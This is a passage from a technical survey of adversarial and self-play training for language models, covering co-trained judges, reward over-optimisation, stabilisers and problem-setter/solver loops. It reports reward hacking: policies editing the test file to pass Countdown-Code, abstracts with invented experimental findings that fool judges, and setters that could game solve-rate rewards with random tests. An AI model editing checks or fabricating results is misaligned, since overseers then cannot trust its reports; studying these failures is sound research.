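RARO's judge has no such size advantage, since it is the same model as the policy, and RARO fell further short of training with a verifier. On a version of Countdown, a 1.5B-parameter model solved 54.4% of puzzles when trained with RARO and 57.7% when trained with a verifier. On DeepMath, a broad collection of mathematics problems, a model of the same size solved 41.3% with RARO and 50.9% with a verifier, while a 7B model solved 57.5% and 66.2%, respectively. RARO still beat all the other methods without a verifier that Cai and colleagues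 tried.

### A judge added to a verifier

A verifier checks only part of what people want. A bug fix that rewrites the whole program may pass the tests and still be useless to the programmer who has to maintain the code. Damani and colleagues therefore gave a VARL policy the judge's score D when its answer passed the verifier and zero when it failed. They tested this in three settings.

The first was bug fixing, with 22,000 faulty Python programs and the fixes people had written for them. Training with the unit tests alone taught the policy to rewrite programs from scratch, even though it was prompted not to. Training with VARL raised the share of working fixes from 50% to 65%, about the same as training with the tests alone, and kept the edits about as small as the human ones.

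For stories, the "verifier" was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which compared each story with a human-written one. A different model, GPT-5.5, did the final evaluation. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on Gemini's comparisons alone did marginally better on this measure but made the style less varied. More than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods.

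The third experiment used a deliberately flawed verifier. In Countdown-Code, the policy submits the test file along with its solution, so it can pass by changing the test. When trained on this reward alone, the policy stopped solving the arithmetic problems and edited the test instead. With VARL, accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Cheating increased at around step 30, then fell to a final rate of about 1%.

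The best-response formula gives a likely reason. About 10% of the demonstrations also cheated. If half of the policy's passing answers cheat, a perfect judge gives a cheating answer a score of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, and an honest one 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64. Cheating scores lower because it is more common in the policy's answers than in the demonstrations. By the same formula, cheating would score higher than honesty if its share fell below 10%, so a perfect judge would eventually train the policy to cheat as often as the demonstrations do. The measured rate was lower than that, but the calculation shows why this protection depends on the quality of the demonstrations.

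### Why the score has to be bounded

VARL could have used another function of D as its reward. The expected reward is the pass rate times the average score of passing answers, and Damani and colleagues derive two requirements from this product.

The score should never be negative, because wrong answers earn zero and the policy could gain by failing the tests if correct answers earned less. The logit, log(D/(1 − D)), is −1.39 at D = 0.2, so it would penalize a correct answer that looked generated. The score should also have an upper limit. The alternative √(D/(1 − D)) is never negative, but it reaches 31.6 at D = 0.999, so a single answer that happens to get a high D could dominate an update.

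D itself meets both requirements. With a perfect judge, its average over the policy's answers is

½ − ¼ · Σ (p − π)² / (p + π)

where p and π are the probabilities of each kind of answer in the references and under the policy. The sum is the Vincze–Le Cam distance, which is zero only when the two distributions match. In the two-outcome example from the first section, the distance is 0.33 and the average score is 0.42. An average above one half is possible only against a judge that is out of date, so a rising reward is no better a sign of progress here than a falling loss is in a GAN.

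The Generative Adversarial Reasoner adds its scores instead of multiplying them. The policy gets up to one point for a correct final answer and up to one for the share of reasoning slices that the judge accepts. Training with this reward raised a 7B model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, from 54.0% to 61.3%, while reinforcement learning on final answers alone reached 56.3%. Because the judge can score unfinished reasoning, Liu and colleagues also tried stopping each attempt after three slices and dropping the final-answer reward. That version reached 57.7% in 6 hours of training, compared with 16 hours for the ordinary method, though its judge was first trained on a stronger model's labels.

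### When the judge alone failed

Damani and colleagues also trained policies on the judge's score without the verifier. In bug fixing, the policies made small, human-looking edits but did not become more accurate. In Countdown-Code, they cheated little but also did not improve meaningfully. RAL, which has no verifier either, succeeded on Countdown-Code. Three differences could explain why the results diverged.

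Bou and colleagues' results first suggest judge size as the explanation. VARL's judge was the same size as its policy, whereas RAL needed a 32B judge to match the verifier on Countdown-Code with a 1.7B policy. But RAL with a 1.7B judge still reached 0.718, far above supervised training, so an equal-sized judge doesn't make learning impossible. A larger judge doesn't always help, either. In GAD, replacing a 3B judge with a 7B one lowered a 3B student's score from 48.9 to 47.8, and a similar change for a 7B student made almost no difference. Ye and colleagues concluded that the judge and student should be evenly matched.

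Training length differs more. VARL made one pass through the data, which for Countdown-Code is about 117 updates. RAL's largest judge overtook the verifier only after 4,000 updates, and by then the policy had written about 17 times as many answers as VARL's. A judge that starts with superficial differences, such as the size of an edit, needs time to exhaust them before correctness becomes the best remaining clue. The shorter training probably explains most of the Countdown-Code result, although the two groups also started from different models and gave their judges different inputs.

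Some tasks are also harder to judge than others. A judge can recognise a valid Countdown expression with a little arithmetic, but to recognise a working program it has to predict what the program does on every test. RARO's results fit this explanation. Its 1.5B model scored 3.3 points below one trained with a verifier on Countdown, where checking is easy, and 9.6 points below on DeepMath, where checking a solution can be as hard as finding one. For bug fixing, a longer run with a larger judge would show whether the obstacle is the task or the amount of training.

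### Frozen judges and reward over-optimisation

Most reward models stay fixed while the policy trains. This avoids the instability of training two models against each other but creates another problem, reward over-optimisation, where the policy keeps raising its score after the score has stopped reflecting quality. Over-optimisation corresponds to a GAN generator's best response to a fixed discriminator.

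Bou and colleagues asked an 8B model for "a scientifically plausible research paper abstract" without naming a field. The 5,000 reference abstracts were all medical or biomedical. In one run, a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, provided the reward by comparing each generated abstract with a real one. Its prompt specified that the real abstracts were biomedical. The reward rose steadily. By step 2,000, however, 125 of 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. Their wording and invented measurements varied, but their subject barely did, and it was outside the intended field.

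With a co-trained 14B judge, nearly all of the abstracts became biomedical. Their variety, measured by the distance between them in a standard text-embedding space, fell at first and then returned to about its starting level. This judge never received a description of the field, so the policy could have learned the field only through the reward.

The run with the frozen judge also had a KL penalty with a coefficient β of 0.05. According to Cai and colleagues, the optimal policy under such a penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With β at 0.05, an abstract that always wins gains a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million, over one that always loses. Training for 2,000 steps doesn't reach this optimum, but with a factor that large, the penalty does little to protect variety against a fixed judge.

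The two judges in this experiment differed in more than whether they were frozen. Haiku was a different model, compared pairs, and gave rewards of only 0 or 1. In a more controlled test with GAD, Ye and colleagues trained a judge on a fixed student's answers for two passes through the data, froze it, and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, about four times the teacher's average. A judge that kept learning stayed stable for thousands of steps.

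Ye and colleagues found no sign of over-optimisation with the co-trained judge, but in their results on the main test set, the 14B student's answers grew from an average of 322 tokens to 439, while the teacher's averaged 329. The researchers also chose which saved copy to report partly by whether its answers were an acceptable length.

Freezing the judge does less harm when another reward also limits the policy. In the Generative Adversarial Reasoner, the policy scored 58.6% on AIME 2024 when trained with a frozen judge and 61.3% with a co-trained one. Both scores beat training on final answers alone, and they differ by less than one of the test's 30 problems.

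Training the judge alongside the policy makes the policy's objective shift during training, as it does in a GAN. In the abstract-writing runs, RAL's reward repeatedly rose while the policy exploited a feature the judge had missed, then fell once the judge learned to recognise it. RARO's rewards also rose and fell when Cai and colleagues trained it to write poems, as did its validation score, although the overall trend was upwards. Oscillating rewards alone could mean that the policy is making steady progress or that it is returning to earlier exploits, much as a GAN can cycle between modes.

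### Writing grant abstracts

RAL's largest experiment offers a way to tell the two apart. Bou and colleagues trained a 32B policy to write abstracts for US National Institutes of Health (NIH) grant proposals from their titles alone. The judge had 235B parameters. The references came from about 20,000 grants funded in 2026, which were unlikely to be in the models' earlier training data. A third of each judge batch paired references with abstracts from the replay buffer.

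The judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered. Its accuracy on older ones stayed high, so the policy could not have gained much by returning to an earlier trick. This suggests that at least some of the swings came from new behavior by the policy, which agrees with the outside evaluations.

In these evaluations, five language models and a group of biomedical researchers received a title with one real and one generated abstract, and had to pick out the generated one. The table shows the percentage of wrong choices. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

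| Source of the abstract | Language models | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | 35% | 55% |
| Same policy before RAL | at most 4% | 44% |
| Supervised training | 4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 21% |

The improvement against language models is large and was measured by evaluators that took no part in training. The human result is weaker evidence for the training, because researchers were already close to guessing before RAL began and the later figure has a margin of error of nine points. The three commercial models wrote from a prompt, without training on NIH abstracts, so their scores measure how recognisable their style is and are little evidence of their scientific ability.

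An abstract can also look real without being good. Later in training, the policy learned to justify its hypotheses with preliminary findings, as real applicants do. It was given only a title, so it invented the findings. One abstract reported that a new treatment had worked in mice, and it convinced all five language models and most of the researchers. The judge compares abstracts with references and has no information about which experiments took place, so it can reward a convincing invention as highly as a true result. Bou and colleagues propose giving both models real results as a next step.

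### Which stabilisers have evidence behind them

All five methods rely on measures to keep the two players in balance, many of them borrowed from GANs. Only some of these measures have been tested by removing them. The main comparisons follow.

| Change | Measure | With | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy warm-up | GAD, 7B, chat score | 50.8 | 49.7 |
| Judge warm-up | GAD, 7B, chat score | 50.8 | 49.0 |
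| Pairwise loss for the judge | GAD, 3B, chat score | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| Replay buffer | RARO, 1.5B, DeepMath accuracy | 41.3% | 35.4% |
| Reasoning by the judge | RARO, 1.5B, DeepMath accuracy | 41.3% | 35.9% |
| Comparison with a reference | RARO, 1.5B, DeepMath accuracy | 41.3% | 36.9% |
| Tie option | RARO, 1.5B, DeepMath accuracy | 41.3% | 38.6% |

**Warm-up** addresses a problem at the start of training, when the policy's answers may be so far from the references that the judge separates them too easily, as an overconfident discriminator does in a GAN. GAD therefore begins with supervised training on the teacher's answers. The judge also needs warm-up. Without it, GAD did slightly worse than supervised training alone, because the judge had not yet learned to tell the policy's answers from the teacher's and gave the policy little useful information. VARL first trains its judge alone for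 20 steps, but Damani and colleagues report no test of that choice.

**An accuracy gate** skips the judge's update when the judge already classifies too well. It is meant to prevent the vanishing gradients that an overly accurate discriminator causes. VARL sets the limit at 80% and RAL mostly at 75%, with a forced update after at most 50 skipped steps. In GRPO, the effect of an overconfident judge depends on whether advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation. If a judge scores four answers 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.002, the division gives the last one an advantage of 1.73, the same as if it alone had passed a verifier. GAD and RAL keep the division, so an overconfident judge can cause large updates based on noise. RARO and VARL leave it out, so their updates shrink instead.

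Neither group tested the gate by removing it. Accuracy is also as doubtful a guide here as it is for GANs. On a task with one right answer, the perfect judge described earlier is more than 75% accurate whenever the policy is right less than half the time. The gate would then pause the judge even though its reward is as good as a verifier's.

**A replay buffer** is the best-supported remedy. It addresses discriminator forgetting, which lets a generator reuse tricks the discriminator had learned to detect. RARO takes half of the judge's examples from earlier answers. Without them, the judge's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and the judge eventually labeled every pair a tie.

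RARO's rewards allow a trivial solution in which the judge always declares a tie. On DeepMath, the judge earns 1 for finding the reference, 0 for choosing the policy's answer and 0.55 for a tie, so it should declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure. If every verdict is a tie, every answer earns the policy 0.6 and learning stops. The judge reached this state when Cai and colleagues removed its reasoning. In a healthy run, ties settle at about 70% of verdicts, and the policy can learn from the rest. A replay buffer is not always necessary, however, since RAL did well on its three checkable tasks without one.

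**Averaged judge weights** smooth sudden changes in the reward. In the grant study, a slowly updated copy of the judge supplied the scores and moved 0.5% of the way towards the current judge at each update. Bou and colleagues report no comparison without averaging. Averaging reduces noise but also makes the reward lag behind the current judge, by about 200 updates in this study, and delay can make circling worse. In the linear Dirac-GAN, a generator that follows an averaged copy of the discriminator's slope spirals outwards even with infinitely small steps.

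**The KL penalty** has theoretical support as a form of damping. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) study a game where a generator corrupts correct steps in a solution and a judge tries to detect the errors. A KL penalty and a bonus for randomness make each player's objective concave in its own policy, so they conclude that optimistic gradient steps converge at a linear rate. The argument applies to probabilities over outputs, not to network weights, and they don't claim that training finds the equilibrium. The argument also has a gap because the game isn't zero-sum. The interaction between the players therefore doesn't cancel out of the symmetric matrix S, and a strong interaction can outweigh the damping.

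Damani and colleagues found that adding the penalty to ordinary training on the flawed verifier did not stop the policy from cheating. They tried three strengths, including zero, and the policy cheated more than 96% of the time at each. They point out that a cheating answer can reuse most of the original model's wording and so incur only a small penalty. These experiments don't test the penalty within co-training. The closest evidence is their remark that Llama models did not train stably on stories without it, while VARL needed no penalty for bug fixing or Countdown-Code.

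**Verifier gating** prevents the policy from earning reward by style alone. Damani and colleagues compared multiplying the verifier's and judge's rewards, as VARL does, with adding them. The choice made little difference in bug fixing. In Countdown-Code, adding the rewards let the policy keep cheating, because a cheating answer still earned the verifier's full point after the judge had learned to recognise it. Multiplying them cancels that point when the judge's score is near zero. VARL also trains its judge only on answers that pass the verifier, so that the judge can't succeed just by spotting wrong answers, but no experiment isolates the effect of this restriction.

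A related measure is to limit what the judge receives. When VARL's judge read whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short. Replacing the stories with short descriptions of their plot, style and tone, written by another model, made training steadier and raised the reward. However, someone has to decide in advance what the descriptions cover, and the judge can't correct faults they leave out.

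## Self-play between a problem-setter and a solver

The judges in the previous section learned from reference answers. Two methods from 2025 need neither reference answers nor human-written questions. In both, a language model sets problems in one role and tries to solve them in another, and reinforcement learning trains both roles. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a Python interpreter to check the answers. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to mathematics with no outside check. Papers call the first role the proposer, challenger, questioner or conjecturer; "setter" refers to all of these below.

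### The loop

In Absolute Zero, a single model plays both roles under different prompts. When the task is to predict a program's output, one round goes like this:

1. Show the model a few of its own earlier tasks and ask for a different one. It writes a program and an input.
2. Run the program on the input. If it works, the output becomes the correct answer. If it fails, discard the task.
3. Let the model attempt the task several times as solver. Each attempt earns 1 if it matches the output and 0 if it doesn't.
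4. Let s be the share of correct attempts. The setter earns 1 − s, or nothing if every attempt failed.
5. Update the model on both rewards.

In the other two kinds of task, the solver works out a missing input or a missing program. Extra penalties discourage badly formatted responses. Although every training task was about code, the average mathematics score of a 7B coding model rose by 15.2 points. Larger models gained more overall, with increases of 5.7 points at 3B parameters, 10.2 at 7B and 13.2 at 14B.

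R-Zero trains two models in turn, a problem-setter and a solver, both starting from the same checkpoint. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) describes its rules. The solver answers each question several times (ten in their runs), and the most common answer counts as correct. The setter's reward is the smaller of *a* and 1 − *a*, where *a* is the share of answers that match the most common one, so the reward is highest when the solver is split evenly. The setter gets no reward for questions where *a* is below 0.3 or above 0.7. The solver then trains on the remaining questions and is rewarded for matching the majority answer.

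### How the game differs from a GAN

A GAN's generator is trained to match a data set, but a problem-setter has no reference distribution, so the rewards specify how hard a problem should be and almost nothing about what it should contain. Self-play also has no intended equilibrium. The setter is supposed to keep producing harder problems for as long as the solver can improve, so the method has failed if both players stop changing early.

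The rewards aren't zero-sum either, though in Absolute Zero they come close. On any task that the solver sometimes gets right, the setter's reward and the solver's average reward add up to 1. If the solver never gets the task right, both rewards are zero. Without this exception, the setter could maximize its reward by setting impossible problems. In R-Zero, the two roles' rewards conflict only while a is above one half. Below that, an easier question raises both rewards.

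As in a GAN, the rewards are a poor measure of progress. If the setter makes the problems harder as fast as the solver improves, the solver's success rate stays flat. It also stays flat if the solver learns nothing and the problems stay equally hard.

### Trivial solutions

Both roles can earn good rewards without the solver learning anything useful. The main ways are:

| Trivial solution | How it earns reward |
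|---|---|
| Unsolvable problems | They earn the maximum if the setter's reward is simply 1 minus the solve rate. |
| Problems with a random outcome | The solve rate is in the rewarded range, but no skill can change it. |
| Near-duplicates | A template that earned reward once can earn it again with new names and numbers. |
| Narrow specialisation | The setter keeps one kind of problem at the right difficulty by making it longer or more tangled. |
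| Agreement on a wrong answer | If agreement stands in for correctness, a shared mistake earns as much as the truth. |

Absolute Zero's exception for unsolved tasks removes only the first of these.

### How a clever setter could win

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, analyse what a sufficiently capable setter would do. In their method, a 32B model inserts bugs into real software projects and then repairs them. Each bug must pass a series of consistency checks. For example, it must make some previously passing tests fail, and undoing the change to any one file must make at least one of those tests pass again. The setter's reward is −1 if the bug fails any check. If the bug is valid, the reward is −0.8 when all or none of the repair attempts succeed, and 1 − 1.8s otherwise, where s is the fraction of attempts that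 succeed.

This rule appears to favour the lowest solve rate above zero. But the setter's reward depends on only eight attempts, and a very hard bug will often produce eight failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the average reward for a valid bug is

1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸

The setter's reward is highest at p = 0.26 (Wei and colleagues give around 0.2), so the setter does best with any problem that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time, regardless of why. With 16 attempts, the maximum would be at 0.17.

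A setter that writes its own tests can earn its best possible average reward with a test that draws a random number and passes 26% of the time. Requiring tests to be repeatable doesn't prevent this, because the test can compute its "random" number from the text of the submitted code. Identical code then always gets the same result, but different attempts get different ones. The test can also make an exception so that the original program always passes. If the tests are fixed, the setter can hide a random failure in the program itself and scramble the whole codebase so that the solver can't find it. In each case, the setter earns this best average and the solver trains on noise. Wei and colleagues call such a setter dominant, but note that the term isn't strictly accurate because the solver could still lower the setter's reward by deliberately doing worse.

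Their second strategy, the "tunnel-vision" challenger, needs much less freedom. A setter could ask only for long multiplications and add digits as the solver improves. Or it could chain problems together and require the solver to get all of them right. If the solver gets each problem right 70% of the time, it solves a chain of four 24% of the time. When its accuracy on each problem rises to 90%, the setter can lengthen the chain to 13, which gives a solve rate of 25%. The setter's reward stays close to its maximum, and the solver never trains on any other kind of problem.

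The rules allow these strategies, but Wei and colleagues don't report finding them in their runs. Over 150 training steps, their model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two collections of real software issues. It did better than a model trained on issues and tests that came from people. They did find a milder failure, in which a setter given a simple prompt tended to make superficial one-line changes. Prompts to delete substantial pieces of code or undo past changes to the project produced more useful bugs.

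Their reward experiment suggests why the setter didn't go further. Replacing the solve-rate reward with a plain pass or fail on the consistency checks made almost no difference to the results. They think the setter learns little about what makes a bug hard from a single noisy number. If so, the reward also put little pressure on the setter to find an exploit, and a longer run or a larger group of attempts might increase that pressure.

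In chess or Go, more self-play explores the rules more thoroughly, and the rules define the skill. Here, thorough exploration would lead to the random test. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend shallow self-play, in which the setter works from large amounts of real code and stays close to the behaviour its instructions initially produced.

### Twelve answers that share a mistake

When no program can check the answers, training usually rewards agreement among them instead. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied a simple version in which the solver answers each question 16 times and each answer earns a reward of k/16, where k is the number of answers that match it, including itself.

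Suppose 12 answers share one mistake and the other four are correct. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average:

| | Reward for agreement | Advantage | Reward for correctness | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 wrong answers | 0.75 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 correct answers | 0.25 | −1.73 | 1 | +1.73 |

The agreement reward produces exactly the opposite of the right update. It makes the mistake more likely, so the next group will probably contain more than 12 copies of it. Once all 16 answers agree, each earns the maximum reward of 1, every advantage is zero, and the reward no longer changes the solver. If the 12 matching answers had been correct, the update would have been the same as with a real check. The agreement reward therefore strengthens whatever answer the solver already gives most often, which helps when that answer is right and does harm when it is wrong.

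Pu and colleagues track the problem by subtracting the solver's true accuracy from the average agreement reward. In the example, the gap is 0.625 − 0.25 = 0.375. It reaches 1 when all the solver's answers agree on the mistake.

### Seven runs with and without a data gate

Pu and colleagues used this set-up to compare two ways of keeping self-play stable. One is to improve the rewards, and the other is to add a data gate, which filters the setter's problems before they enter the training pool. Their gate runs each program twice and admits it only if it works and gives the same output both times. With the gate off, any response in a readable format enters the pool.

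Qwen3-4B-Base played both roles, and the task was to predict a Python program's output. The solver's reward depended on either the true output or agreement. The setter earned 1 minus the solver's accuracy, measured against either the true output or the setter's own claimed answer. The last column of the table gives results for a second, artificial task.

| Setter's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Gate | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, twin task |
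|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | on | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | on | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Own claimed answer | Agreement | on | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own claimed answer | True output | off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Agreement | off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Own claimed answer | Agreement | off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| *Before training* | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

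On Python, whether training succeeded depended on the gate. With the gate, even the run in which neither reward used the true output reached an accuracy of 0.67. Without it, accuracy fell from 0.14 to nearly zero under every combination of rewards.

The ungated runs failed in two ways. With the agreement reward, the solver's answers converged on shared mistakes, and the gap between reward and accuracy reached about 1 within roughly 200 steps. When the solver's reward used the true output, the pool filled with programs that have no single true output, because their results depend on random ordering, how the computer displays decimals, or side effects. Pu and colleagues say the reward then carries no information. This explains why the solver stopped learning, but it doesn't obviously explain why accuracy fell so far below its starting level.

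The twin task separates the two failures. It replaces Python with a tiny language of 15 operators and two whole-number variables, in which every valid expression has exactly one output. The model can't have seen this language in its earlier training. Without the gate, solvers rewarded for agreement still got worse, but solvers rewarded for the true output stayed near their starting accuracy of 0.53. Pu and colleagues' claim that no reward is enough without the gate therefore applies to Python, where a program's output can be ambiguous, and not to the small language, where the interpreter already does part of what the gate does.

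The differences among the better twin-task scores are also too small to interpret. Each score comes from 150 test problems and has a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference between 0.58 without the gate and 0.61 with it could be due to chance.

### Why a better-informed setter made things worse

Among the ungated Python runs with the agreement reward, collapse came sooner when the setter's reward used the true output. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They attribute it to the setter's clean, well-formed programs, on which the solver's answers converge faster, whether or not they are correct.

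The reward formulas suggest a second reason. When the solver's answers all agree on a mistake, both roles receive the maximum reward of 1. The solver is rewarded for agreement, and the setter receives 1 minus the solver's accuracy, which is zero. Absolute Zero's rule of giving the setter no reward for unsolved problems would remove the setter's incentive, but the reward that Pu and colleagues describe has no such rule. Training with the same two rewards was stable with the gate on, however, so the incentive alone doesn't cause a collapse.

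It is unclear how general the paradox is. On the twin task, the run with the better-informed setter ended with an accuracy of 0.38, compared with 0.18 for the other run.

### A gate that leaks

Real filters make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues also let a fraction of the invalid programs through. They tried seven leak rates from 0 to 1 in the run where neither reward used the true output.

A leak of 5% raised the gap between reward and accuracy on the training problems from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on test problems of the same kind fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at a 20% leak, but dropped to 0.004 at 40%. A broader test that mixed in other kinds of problem showed no damage at 40%, with a score of 0.329 compared with 0.313 before training, so the broad average alone would have hidden the collapse on the task the model was training for. The gap on the training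 problems was the earliest warning sign, but measuring it requires the true answers.

Theory for a fixed set of tasks predicts that learning continues as long as the filter admits valid tasks more often than invalid ones. Here, that means the filter can admit any share of invalid tasks below 100%. In self-play, the invalid tasks it admits also lead the setter to write more of them, so learning stops at a much lower share.

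The strict gate also has a drawback, because late in training it let fewer than 1% of the setter's problems into the pool. The solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from stored problems, and stopped improving after about 440. Loosening the gate partway through didn't help. When Pu and colleagues introduced a 5% leak after 150 steps, accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under the strict gate. But the run with a 5% leak from the beginning had done almost as well as the strict one, so some of that difference may be due to chance.

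### A setter that aims where the solver used to be

Even with perfect answers, the setter has a moving target. Fan, Ye and Lin (2026), in *DARC*, isolate this problem in a model with one number per player. The solver has ability φ, a problem has difficulty τ, and the chance of solving it is

1 / (1 + e^(τ − φ))

The setter's reward is highest when this chance is one half, which happens when τ equals φ. Let φ be 0 and τ be 0.4. The solver succeeds 40% of the time, so the problems are slightly too hard, and the setter lowers τ to 0.3. This would bring the old solver's success rate closer to one half, at 43%. But the solver has meanwhile improved to φ = 1. It would have succeeded 65% of the time at the old difficulty and succeeds 67% of the time at the new one, so the setter's step moved the success rate further from one half.

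Fan and colleagues prove that the setter's step goes in the wrong direction whenever its problems are too hard by less than the amount the solver is about to improve. Lowering the setter's learning rate doesn't fix this, because it makes the step smaller without changing its direction.

The theorem shows that the setter will lag behind the solver and sometimes step the wrong way, but it covers only a single step and doesn't prove that the loop diverges. After a wrong step, the setter's problems would be too easy, and its next update would make them harder. The model also assumes that the solver improves by a fixed amount whatever problems it gets, so the model lacks the two-way feedback that causes cycling in GANs. Whether the lag and wrong steps matter depends on how fast the setter can follow the solver.

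In practice, the difficulty moves erratically. Fan and colleagues reproduced R-Zero and tested each iteration's solver on every iteration's questions. The questions got harder with the third setter, easier for every solver with the fourth, and harder again with the fifth. In a stable loop, later questions should be harder for any given solver.

DARC trains the setter first and then freezes it. The setter receives a document and a target difficulty, and its reward depends on a fixed solver, so its objective doesn't change during training. A new solver then trains on the finished questions, from easy to hard. Its labels come from a majority vote among answers by the same model when it can see the source document, which should make a shared mistake less likely. Averaged over three base models and nine tests, DARC gained 10.9 points and beat both R-Zero and Absolute Zero. But it also uses documents,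 which those two methods don't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of training the roles separately.

Freezing the setter makes the supply of problems more stable but can also limit it. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) froze the setter, and the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the setter produced, leaving few to learn from. Wei and colleagues similarly found that training only on bugs saved from earlier self-play did worse than continuing to generate new ones.

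### Early loss of variety

R-Zero penalises questions in the same batch that share too much wording. Dineen and colleagues found that this didn't preserve variety. They ran the loop for five iterations with 4B- and 8B-parameter models, and most of the loss of variety came between the first and second iterations. The number of distinct question types, estimated from text embeddings, stopped growing. Measures of shared wording hardly changed, so the penalty couldn't detect the loss of variety.

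Over the same step, the solver's average agreement with its own majority answer rose from 0.50 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.71 to 0.92 for the larger. Dineen and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the setter finding a few templates that satisfy the reward. But the setter gets no reward for questions with agreement above 0.7, and by the last iteration only 6.4% of the larger model's questions were in the rewarded range. It looks more like the setter fell behind its solver, as in Fan and colleagues' model, and had too little variety left to catch up.

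Vocabulary dropout keeps the setter from reusing one fixed phrasing by blocking a random 15% or 25% of the vocabulary for each batch of questions. For the 8B model, blocking 25% raised the solver's average score on six mathematics tests from 39.4 to 43.8. For the 4B model, blocking 15% raised the score from 38.3 to 39.3, but blocking 25% lowered it to 36.5, probably because a small model has fewer other ways to phrase a question.

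Dropout increased variety without making the questions more reliable. By the last iteration, the 8B setter with dropout produced 1,408 questions in the rewarded range, and an outside model confirmed the stated answers to 325 of them. Without dropout, the figures were 510 and 163. Dropout therefore roughly doubled the number of questions with confirmed answers, but their share fell from 32% to 23%. To check that the variety was useful, Dineen and colleagues kept only the questions whose answers a different outside model had confirmed, and trained a new 4B model on each set. The model trained on the dropout questions averaged 41.3 on seven tests, compared with 38.2 for the one trained on the ordinary questions.

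### When the solver becomes too predictable

The solver can also lose variety, which removes the setter's reward. If the solver always gives the same answer to a given problem, its solve rate is either 0 or 1, and Absolute Zero's rule gives the setter no reward in either case.

Bailey and colleagues studied this problem with a 7B model that proves theorems in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. In their main run, the solver trained only on correct proofs of problems it solved at most half the time. The entropy (randomness) of its output stayed stable, and the setter could learn. When they instead trained the solver with CISPO, a group-based method like GRPO, entropy fell quickly, solve rates bunched at 0 and 1, and the setter stopped learning. Self-play with CISPO did no better than training with CISPO on the target theorems alone.

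The full method also addresses narrow specialisation. The setter receives a theorem that the solver hasn't yet proved and writes an easier, related one. A frozen copy of the starting model, called the Guide, scores how relevant and cleanly stated the new theorem is. The setter's reward is this score multiplied by a reward for difficulty, so a hard but irrelevant theorem gets little reward.

Without the Guide, the setter drifted towards convoluted statements. Fewer than 10% of the target theorems' conclusions join alternatives with "or", but the share rose above 80% in the setter's statements, and their conclusions became nearly ten times as long. This resembles the tunnel-vision strategy that Wei and colleagues described. The setter produced more solvable problems than before, but they helped less with the target theorems.

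Bailey and colleagues estimated that their method would eventually solve 67.1% of the roughly 3,300 targets with the Guide and 65.5% without it. They treat differences below 1.1 points with caution, so the Guide's 1.6-point benefit is real but small. Starting from an unproved theorem seems to matter more. When they removed both this and the Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning, whose estimated limit was about seven points below the full method's.

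### Tasks with no right answer

Neither an interpreter nor a majority vote works for essays or advice, so a judge has to supply the reward. Language Self-Play (2025) used a fixed judge. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) argue in *J-Zero* that a fixed judge limits progress, because the solver stops learning once the judge can't distinguish its better answers from its worse ones. Their method trains the judge along with the problem-setter and solver.

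The judge learns without human labels, from pairs of answers where the way each was produced should indicate which is better. In one kind of pair, the solver's answer counts as better than the setter's own attempt, because only the solver is trained to answer problems. In the other, an answer that combines solutions to smaller parts of the problem counts as better than one written all at once.

Chu and colleagues tested these assumptions with an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8. It chose the solver's answer over the setter's 88% of the time at first and about 66% later. It chose the assembled answer only 21% of the time in the first iteration, so most of those labels were probably wrong. In later iterations, it chose the assembled answer 70 to 80% of the time.

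R-Zero reached its best score at the second iteration and then declined, while J-Zero improved through all ten iterations. A version of J-Zero with a frozen judge kept up with the full version for three iterations and then levelled off, finishing 1.7 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones. This is good evidence that the judge should keep learning. But ten iterations is a short run, since each contained only 15 solver updates, and the judge began as a reward model already trained on preference data.

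### Filtering data or designing rewards

Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering matters more than reward design. This is convincing within their experiments, and Wei and colleagues' result supports it, since nearly all of the effect came from the consistency checks and little from the solve-rate reward. A filter keeps bad problems out of the pool, so the solver can't learn from them whatever the reward.

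But a validity check can remove only invalid problems. In the Lean experiments, the checker accepted no false proofs, yet the setter still drifted towards valid problems from which the solver learned little. Those runs lasted about 200 rounds of self-play, and the drift became serious only after millions of attempts. The experiments that favour filtering were shorter, so they may have ended before this kind of failure could appear. Most likely, self-play needs filtering to survive at all, and how long it stays useful depends on the setter's instructions and rewards.

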